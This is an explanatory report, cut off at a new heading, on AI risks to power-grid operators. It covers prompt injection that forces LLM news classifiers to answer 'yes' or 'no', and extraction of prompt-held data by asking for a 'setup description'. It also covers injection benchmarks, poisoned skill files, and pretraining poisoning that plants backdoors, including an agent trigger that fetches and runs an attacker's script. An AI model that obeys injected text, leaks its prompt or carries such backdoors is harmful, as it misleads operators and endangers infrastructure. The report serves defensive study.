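For the first experiment, Li and colleagues reused the data used for Wang and Li's trained classifier. The records were stored as tokens, so the researchers converted them back into text and manually selected the 423 labelled messages about renewable energy facilities. All five LLMs received the same system prompt. Four ran through their developers' APIs, and the fifth, a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, ran on rented cloud machines.

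The attacker in this experiment can alter messages before they reach the model but never sees its answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could intercept messages in transit, though an attacker who writes a news item could presumably put the sentence in it directly. The attacker also knows roughly what the model is for and what form its answers take. Li and colleagues note that companies sometimes publish what their systems do, and cite a Microsoft article about automation at the utility Pacific Gas and Electric.

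The attack added a sentence to the end of every message that described the message as a special case and told the model how to answer. One version told the model to answer "yes", another told it to answer "no", and a third told it to reverse whatever it would have answered.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Normal recall | Accuracy, forced "yes" | Accuracy, forced "no" | Accuracy, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
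| GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.6% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 93.1% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 | 88.9% | 92.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.1% | 83.7% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.8% | 87.1% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 35.0% |
| Wang and Li's classifier | 88.5% | 93.8% | not attacked | not attacked | not attacked |

All five models have the same 52.2% accuracy in the forced "no" column because they answered "no" every time, which is right for every non-incident and wrong for every incident. So 221 of the 423 messages were non-incidents and the other 202 were incidents. GPT-4 normally caught about 188 of the incidents. After the attack it caught none, although its 52.2% accuracy might suggest that it still worked half the time.

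Forcing "yes" does less damage because the model then flags every real incident. But it also flags nearly everything else, so the staff have to read all the messages themselves, as they did before they had a model. Gemini 2.0 was least affected by this version, but still raised false alarms on 172 of the 221 non-incidents.

The reversal only partly worked. A perfect reversal would have cut GPT-4's accuracy from 93.8% to 6.2%, but accuracy fell only to 43.4%. The precision and recall figures show that GPT-4 changed almost all of its "no" answers to "yes" but left most of its "yes" answers alone, so the reversal was close to a second forced "yes". An instruction that depends on the model's own answer seems harder to follow than one that dictates the answer.

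A real attacker who wanted to hide one accident at a wind farm would need to alter only the report of that accident, which would lower the model's accuracy over 423 messages by less than a quarter of a percentage point. An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the change. The added sentence is so out of place that anyone who read the message would notice it immediately, but the model is there so that people don't have to read every message.

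A missing reason could also have alerted the operator. The system prompt required a reason after each verdict, while the sentences that forced an answer asked only for the verdict. A simple program could reject answers without a reason. Li and colleagues did not test such a check, and an attacker who knew about it could ask for a reason as well.

### Why a message can work as an instruction

Website developers dealt with a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of a database command where the website expects, say, a name, and the website pastes it into its own command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database can only treat the input as a value.

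David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that LLMs have no equivalent. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An LLM converts everything it receives into one sequence of tokens and repeatedly calculates

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. In the news classifier, t₁ to t₁₀₀ might be the operator's instructions and t₁₀₁ to t₁₂₀ the message. Nothing in the formula records who wrote which token, and the markers that developers put between the parts are tokens too.

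The "yes" or "no" at the start of the answer is the next token the model generates. The operator's instructions make those two words far more likely than any others, and the attacker's sentence makes "no" more likely than "yes". The operator's instructions and the attacker's sentence both work because the developer trained the model to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also why the prompted classifier was so easy to build. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate directives from content "instruction boundary collapse".

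David C therefore compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because the technology has no distinction between instructions and data, and the methods for making it safer are all attempts to add one.

### What an attacker needs for each kind of attack

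Ruan and colleagues point out that a false-data attack on a grid requires some knowledge of the grid's current operating conditions, which has been a significant barrier in practice. The attackers in *ConAML* also had to control at least ten meters, train a substitute model and finish their calculations before the next reading. The attacker in the news experiment needed access to one message, a guess at the model's purpose and a sentence of plain English. The same sentences worked unchanged on five models from four companies.

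The numerical attacker can do more harm, though. Someone who chooses c in the attack a = Hc decides exactly how wrong the operator's estimate of the grid's state will be, and the operator may act on that estimate within minutes. The news attacker can only flip a yes-or-no answer in a system that helps staff find out about incidents sooner. Prompt injection is the easier attack, but it would be the more dangerous one only if the LLM had a more important job.

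Grid readings overlap, so a crude attacker who changes one meter triggers the residual test. An operator can't check a single news message this way. But several outlets often report the same accident, and an operator who compares their reports forces the attacker to alter all of them.

### Data held in the prompt

The second experiment imitates an assistant in a control centre. Li and colleagues put raw data in the system prompt and told the models to give users only summaries of it. The data came from a monthly US government survey of electric utilities and included each utility's name, state and number of automated meters. It is public, so the experiment exposed no secrets. Li and colleagues expect attackers who try to extract raw data this way to be mostly insiders, since companies should not give sensitive data to a public chatbot. But a badly configured customer chatbot would let outsiders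 do the same.

When the researchers asked directly for all the data, the models refused in all 100 tests. When they then asked for the same content as a technical description of how the assistant had been set up, all the models disclosed all the data in all 100 tests.

The perfect scores are less informative than they seem, because the researchers changed the data from test to test but do not describe a comparable range of wordings. The 100 refusals show that the models reliably recognised one kind of request, but the second half of the experiment showed that these refusals did not predict how the models would respond to another kind. An operator who tests an assistant by asking it directly for confidential information could easily gain false confidence in it.

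Developers have trouble keeping their prompts private too. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that a well-known jailbreaker published the system prompt and tool definitions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about two hours after the model's release in November. The text was 953,659 characters long, about 30 times the length of the version Anthropic had published. Operators should probably assume that a determined user can read anything in the prompt.

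Trained models also leak information. Xu and colleagues mention membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Against an electricity theft detector, the attacker might enter one household's readings and judge from the detector's confidence whether it had trained on them. The attacker would learn one uncertain fact about a record they already had, whereas the assistant in the experiment output whole tables that the attacker had never seen.

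Data in a prompt is much easier to protect, however. Once the operator deletes it, the model no longer has it, while removing a record's influence from a trained model generally requires retraining. The assistant also didn't need the raw figures. Ordinary software could have calculated the summaries and passed only those to the LLM, so the LLM could not have revealed the full table. Fine-tuning an LLM on confidential documents removes this advantage, because the information is then in the weights and the model may reproduce some of it.

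Prompt disclosure could also aid the attacks on meter data. Ruan and colleagues warn that an attacker could query a grid operator's LLM for the operating details that a false-data attack requires. If an assistant's prompt described the grid's layout and line properties, a leak could give the attacker most of H. This is still only an argument, because the second experiment shows that the models would reveal such data but did not include an attack on a grid.

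### How fair the comparison with the classifier is

In tests by Li and colleagues, the LLMs were at least as accurate as the trained classifier, but most of the differences were small. With 423 messages, an accuracy of about 90% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way, so only GPT-4 has a clear lead over the classifier's 88.5%. The classifier has the highest recall of the six models, at 93.8%, which matters to an operator who mainly fears missing an incident.

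The test messages were different too, and the published scores make it possible to estimate by how much. Let p be the share of incidents among the classifier's test messages. A recall of 93.8% means that it missed 6.2% of the incidents, which is 0.062p of all messages. A precision of 89.0% means 11 false alarms for every 89 correct ones, which adds another 0.116p. Since the accuracy was 88.5%, the errors must come to 11.5% of all messages:

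0.062p + 0.116p = 0.115, so p ≈ 0.65

About 65% of the classifier's test messages were therefore incidents, compared with 48% of the LLMs'. If the classifier's error rates on incidents and non-incidents stayed the same, its accuracy on the LLMs' mix would be about 86%, which favours the LLMs slightly. However, the researchers selected the LLMs' messages by hand, which may have removed some confusing ones.

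The classifier was built on BERT, so the comparison is also between two systems that rely on pretraining. The study shows that five LLMs are easy to mislead, but it doesn't show that the classifier is harder to mislead, because nobody attacked it. The classifier has no channel for instructions, but an attacker could still search for words that lower its score. A fair test would give both systems the same 423 messages and let attackers with equal access and time try their best to mislead each one.

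Finally, the experiment's setup made the attack easier. The system prompt did not warn the models that messages might contain instructions, and it did not mark where a message began or ended. The added sentence was also the last thing the models read before answering, which seems to make an injection more likely to succeed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) found that injections at the end of a prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those hidden at random places in a document.

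### How well newer models resist

The five LLMs are old, and developers have since trained their models specifically against injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The attackers hid text in material the agent would read, such as an e-mail or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it.

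Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. The true upper bound may be higher, since participants varied in skill and an automated attacker can do much better. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections and tried it on a copy of the competition's scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%.

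OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override the developer's instructions. The model did less well against a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

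On OpenAI's own test, failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. On the Gray Swan attacks they fell about threefold, or perhaps three and a half times if the figures are converted to single attempts. The two tests differ in other ways, but the model could plausibly be better at resisting attacks from the system that trained it than attacks from elsewhere. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports, however, that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack repeated many times.

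The number of attempts matters at least as much as the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.21%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't. VentureBeat quotes results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for a model operating a graphical interface, where a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail in others however often they are repeated.

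A model that scores well on one prompt injection benchmark can still be weak on other tests. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but in other tests of coding and computer use it scored between two earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites researchers who found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and who complained that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Anthropic says that the successor to Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, is the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini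 4 Carbon.

### Injection in industrial documents

Most of these tests involve office work and programming. A November 2026 study by Watson and colleagues used tasks closer to what an infrastructure operator might do. They had five LLMs produce documents such as maintenance work orders, chemical hazard summaries and quality inspection reports from source material they had written for the test. They injected instructions into the source material or the end of the prompt. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded.

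The choice of model made the biggest difference. Three small open-weight models, including the Llama model that Li and colleagues used, failed between 83.8% and 89.7% of the time. GPT-4o failed 55.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet failed 10.7% of the time. (The paper gives two different version numbers for Claude Sonnet.) This creates a dilemma for operators, because small open-weight models failed most often but are the easiest to run on site without an outside connection. Larger open-weight models may well do better, but the experiment did not include any.

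The type of attack also mattered. Claude Sonnet never followed an injection that openly told it to ignore its instructions. But when the injection claimed that some information was wrong and needed correcting, Claude Sonnet made the change in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o made it in every trial. For maintenance work orders, this kind of attack succeeded in 97% of trials across all five models. Watson and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to treat a correction as an attack because it looks like a normal part of the job.

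Whether this is still prompt injection is debatable. A supplier who writes the wrong pressure rating in a data sheet has injected no instruction, and a trained model or a busy engineer might also copy the figure. Even an LLM that perfectly ignored instructions in its data could not detect a plausible lie. Watson and colleagues propose checking facts against more than one source, which would help against both injected instructions and false data.

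The problem is even harder when a file consists entirely of instructions, because a filter that looks for instructions in data can't pick out the malicious ones. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", which are files of guidance and code that users add to an agent for a particular task. In one example, a skill for making presentations includes a rule to upload a backup copy of every document to a server. Whether that rule is sensible or amounts to theft depends on whether the company owns the server. Attacks hidden in skills succeeded up to 80% of the time on agents built with frontier models.

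### Whether developers can eliminate prompt injection

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Schmotz and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor simple filters will solve it for skills. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have easily beaten some defences with reported attack success rates of zero by adapting to them. The laboratories have not declared the problem solved, but their results are better than this pessimism would suggest. OpenAI describes its test of users overriding instructions as "saturated", meaning that the model scores so close to 100% that the test can no longer measure progress.

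The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The argument from the mechanism shows that nothing guarantees protection against injection, but not that the failure rate must stay high, and the rate has fallen a great deal since the experiments with GPT-4. Trained detectors also have no general guarantee against adversarial examples, and utilities can still find them somewhat useful.

A low failure rate in a developer's test does not establish that the risk to an operator is low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

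How much the lower failure rate helps an operator depends largely on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who wants to hide a particular accident may have only one report to alter and no way of seeing whether the attack worked. Against that attacker, cutting the failure rate from nearly 100% to 0.21% is a large improvement. But someone who would be satisfied with any false alarm can send hundreds of messages and needs only one to work. David C recommends logging inputs, outputs and failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them.

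He also advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. One rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An LLM that reads e-mails from strangers would then have no access to tools that strangers may not use. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds even when an injection succeeds. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

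The news classifier already satisfies this rule, since it has no tools and can only answer "yes" or "no" with a reason. But the rule does not prevent a false "no", because "no" is a permitted answer. An operator could guard against that by running a trained classifier alongside the LLM and having a person read any message on which the two disagree. The attacker would then have to write one message that works as an instruction to the LLM and also lowers the classifier's score. Li and colleagues did not test this combination, though they had the data to do so, and it would require the training effort that the prompt was supposed to save.

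## Poisoned training text and base models shared by many operators

Prompt injection targets a finished model. An attacker can also try to put a backdoor into the model itself by publishing text that a developer later collects for pretraining. If the attempt succeeds, every operator who uses that model gets the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much poisoned training text an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they report that at least one simple kind of backdoor requires a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, not a fixed percentage of the training text. Researchers had assumed a fixed percentage, which would protect large models because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

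### The 250-document experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

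The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in which the model writes normally until it sees a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produces gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers could measure whether a model had learned this behaviour straight after pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours can only be measured after further training.

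Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

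The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The documents are longer on average than their recipe suggests, probably because the team drew the gibberish from one tokeniser's vocabulary and trained the models with another. A shorter average would make their share of the training text even smaller. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the text. If the attack had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

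Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned text. The trigger also appears only in the poisoned text, which probably helps the attacker because nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns about the trigger.

The same pattern appeared when the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German at a trigger, though further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. It also appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with dangerous requests that were followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

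The pretraining result has large gaps, which the researchers acknowledge. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much bigger. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards than to make it produce gibberish. The team also did not give the pretrained models the later training that turns them into assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

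A real attacker would also have to get the poisoned documents into the training set, a step the researchers skipped by adding the documents themselves. Anthropic considers this step the main obstacle in practice, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer.

### How planted text could reach a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments so as not to spam real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

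P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. But the first factor accounts for pages that have no comments, which an attacker could skip. Without that factor, the number falls to about 6,300, assuming all those sites accept the comment and leave it up.

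The figure of 250 may not apply to the simulated comments, however, because they averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of the documents used by Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. An attack written as plausible prose is therefore harder to remove than the one in the 250-document experiment.

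### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Two studies from 2026 followed planted text through the later stages of training, and they seem to disagree about large models.

Graf and colleagues planted opinions in the training text, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus, and checked which company a model favoured. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 19.0 percentage points. Training on clean instructions and answers then reduced this increase to 2.6 points. After this training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

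Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in models that became agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without touching the model again. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any folder path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a company's machines.

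The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Folder name as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
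| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it is on a single attempt, since a result of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. However, an attacker gets many attempts against an agent that works all day.

Larger models therefore kept less of the planted opinion but more of the planted command. The cause is uncertain because the two experiments differ in several ways. One plausible explanation is that training on ordinary conversations affects how a model compares companies in general, while nothing in the clean data corrects a rule about one odd trigger.

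The attack worked far better when the planted documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note describing a routine software fix, than when they were sample conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command. With the folder trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.7% for the factual documents and only 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned a belief about what the situation required, and that later training taught it to use tools but did not correct the belief.

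This study fills two of the gaps left by Souly and colleagues, because the behaviour was harmful and survived later training. But the attack needed far more text, about 500,000 documents at a rate of 0.1%. With 2,500 documents, which had roughly as much text in total as the 250 in the earlier experiment, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. That figure comes from a single training run. The models were also smaller than those of Souly and colleagues, so it is still unclear how frontier models would behave.

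Triggers that occur naturally matter for infrastructure because an attacker targeting one power company could use the company's name, or the brand of its control equipment, and wait for the operator's own documents to activate the backdoor. Nobody has shown this for a utility, but the folder experiment used the same principle.

### Poison in the operator's own data

Reaching an operator's own training data, through its meters, database or news feed, is usually harder than posting comments on websites. But an attacker who gains access may need only a small number of poisoned samples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which exploits how language models track word positions, achieved an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned training samples.

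Ninety samples would make up 1.7% of the 5,190 records behind Wang and Li's classifier. At 30 seconds each, one person could read all the records in about 43 hours. Reading 260 billion tokens at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take the same person nearly 1,500 years. A reader might miss the poisoned records, but the classifier's operator can also trace where a record came from, remove a suspicious batch and retrain the model.

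Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model. An operator that trains its own model can do this itself, but one that uses a pretrained LLM has to trust that the developer has done it, because the developer holds the training data.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

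If an operator tests a model on 3,000 typical messages and finds no dangerous answers, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This applies only to messages like those in the test. An attacker can deliberately send a message containing the trigger, and a model that never fails on ordinary messages can fail every time it receives that one.

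Searching for the trigger by brute force is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years.

Comparing capability scores doesn't help much either. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on ordinary shell tasks. The model in *MetaBackdoor* lost less than 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on its own task, but about 5.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A drop of that size could raise suspicion only if the tester had a clean copy of the same model, which an operator who downloads a model does not have.

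Tests on the operator's own systems are more likely to reveal poisoning when the trigger is an ordinary word than when it is a rare string, which even realistic tests miss. If an agent misbehaves on 8% of attempts when it sees a certain company's name, a few dozen realistic tests at that company would probably reveal the problem, but a public benchmark would not.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider controlling the agent's actions the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, a malicious command still has to run to do harm, and ordinary software can block any command that is not on an approved list. As with prompt injection, these limits do not stop the model from giving a wrong answer.

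### Downloaded files, fine-tuning and updates

A model's supply chain extends beyond its training text. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, warns that attackers can manipulate the data, the model or the software that runs it.

Some model file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain code that runs when software opens the file, so a downloaded model can do harm before anyone uses it. The safetensors format prevents this attack by storing the weights without executable code, but it doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights themselves. A digital signature proves that the file is the one the publisher released, which helps against tampering in transit but not against a careless or dishonest publisher. The same precautions apply to a small trained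 classifier that an operator buys from a contractor.

Many downloaded models are versions that somebody else has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning such a model again on trusted data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simpler backdoor had a persistence of only 4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but a backdoor whose trigger was optimised to survive further training remained almost fully effective. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) describes how even harmless-looking examples can do this, so a filter that removes only offensive or dangerous text will miss them.

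Updates can cause problems even without an attacker, because a developer may replace the model behind an API, or a vendor may change the model inside its product, after the operator has finished testing. Newer versions are usually better on average, but Claude Mythos 5 was less resistant to prompt injection than one of its predecessors on some tests.

A new version of a model can also make different errors while its average accuracy stays the same. GPT-4 got about 26 of the 423 news messages wrong. A successor with the same accuracy could get 26 different messages wrong, and the two versions would disagree on 52 messages. If one of the new errors concerned a type of accident that the old model always caught, a procedure that relied on the model catching it would no longer be safe. An operator should therefore keep the old answers and compare them with the new ones message by message. Retrained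 theft detectors need the same comparison, but the utility decides when to retrain them and can go back to the previous model file.

An operator needs a list of components to know which systems an update or a newly discovered flaw affects. Software companies already compile such lists, called software bills of materials, and versions for AI add the base model, its exact version, the training datasets, any fine-tuning and the supporting libraries. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, a utility with good lists could quickly locate every affected product, including those whose vendors never advertised which model they use. The list wouldn't help find an undiscovered backdoor, and its entry for training data would be nearly empty for most pretrained LLMs.

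### When many operators use the same model

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several systems that people had treated as separate. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), a paper from Stanford University, describes how this could happen with AI. When many applications build on one pretrained model, they all inherit its defects. The paper calls the trend towards a few shared models "homogenization".

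Suppose each of 100 utilities has a 1% chance of losing an AI tool on any given day. On average, one utility loses its tool each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more utilities lose their tools on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use one model through the same API and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still one a day, but every utility loses its tool on the same day, on average one day in 100. Utilities often cope with emergencies by borrowing staff or power from their neighbours, which is difficult when the neighbours have lost the same tool.

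People notice an outage immediately, but a shared error can go undetected. Consider 25 utilities whose demand forecasts are each typically wrong by 100 megawatts. The typical error of the total is

100 × √(25 + 25 × 24 × ρ) megawatts

where ρ is the correlation between any two utilities' errors. With independent errors (ρ = 0), many cancel out and the total is off by 500 megawatts. With identical errors (ρ = 1), it is off by 2,500 megawatts. Separately trained forecasters don't reach ρ = 0, since they may rely on the same weather forecast, and even ρ = 0.2 gives about 1,200 megawatts. A shared pretrained forecaster would push ρ higher, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

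In *Load-Bearing*, a December report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) apply the concern about concentration to US infrastructure. They warned in 2024 about dependence on a handful of cloud companies, and they think several large cloud outages since then have confirmed the warning. AI investment is now concentrated in a few companies as well. They add that AI is likely to replace some of the people who could otherwise step in when it fails, and that AI also depends on infrastructure, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore cut off a remote LLM that a grid operator relied on to restore power.

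How serious this risk is today depends on what the shared models do. According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment and LLMs in business networks, so losing a popular LLM would mostly interrupt office work for now. Task-specific models can also have common-mode failures. If one vendor sells the same trained detector to 50 utilities, an adversarial example that works against one copy will probably work against all of them.

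Buying models from several developers helps less than it seems to. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports on research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) finds extreme concentration in the industry's inputs, including chips and training data. Among the open training sets that Graf and colleagues describe, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents in one and all of them in two others, so a poisoned page in that archive could reach several developers at once. The injected sentences in the news experiment also worked on models from four companies.

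Running a downloaded model on site protects an operator from API outages and from losing access because of a foreign government's decision, a danger described by Haefner (2026) in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*. It does not protect against flaws in the weights, and it slows repairs because each operator has to install the corrected version itself.

### Whether a large developer is still the safer choice

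Still, a good argument for sharing models is that it spreads the cost of security across many operators. If a developer spends $50 million on security and testing and serves 1,000 utilities, the cost is $50,000 per utility, and each utility benefits from all of the work. Hardly any water company could hire people to search for backdoors, let alone pretrain 72 models to study how poisoning works. Nor could a utility alone do work like OpenAI's automated search for prompt injections, which contributed to a large fall in its models' failure rate. A central developer can also correct a flaw for all its API customers at once, whereas 1,000 separately trained models may each have flaws that nobody looks for.

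Whether this outweighs the common-mode risk depends on how the damage grows when failures coincide. Return to the 100 utilities, and suppose that the shared model is ten times as reliable as their own, with a 0.1% chance of failing each day. If ten simultaneous failures do ten times as much damage as one, the shared model causes a tenth of the damage. But suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten at once are 100 times as bad as one. The expected daily damage, in units of one isolated failure, is then

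separate models: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 1² ≈ 2

shared model: 0.001 × 100² = 10

The more reliable model now does five times as much damage, and it would have to be about 50 times as reliable as the separate models to do only as much damage as they do. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for searching maintenance documents, since one utility's delay hardly affects another. The second may be closer for forecasts that determine how much generation a connected grid keeps in reserve.

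A developer's interests also differ from the utilities' interests. The developer bears only part of the losses from a blackout, and it may test mainly for the problems that most of its customers have. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that the vulnerabilities of AI systems extend across companies, so no company can defend against them alone.

Operators can reduce the damage by keeping another way to do the job. For classifying news reports, they could keep the old trained classifier, as long as it doesn't depend on the same base model or cloud service. For a control room, they could keep a manual procedure. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to operate equipment without it, so that procedure is a reliable fallback only if staff practise it with the AI switched off.

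## Document search at a nuclear plant and outage reports at a grid operator

Operators have so far used LLMs mostly for office work. The first one inside a US nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon in California, helps staff search documents. A second system does work more closely tied to the equipment. It helps the organisation that runs most of California's grid check requests to take power lines and generators out of service, and the approved requests go into the studies that engineers use to plan the next day's operation.

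### Searching the paperwork at Diablo Canyon

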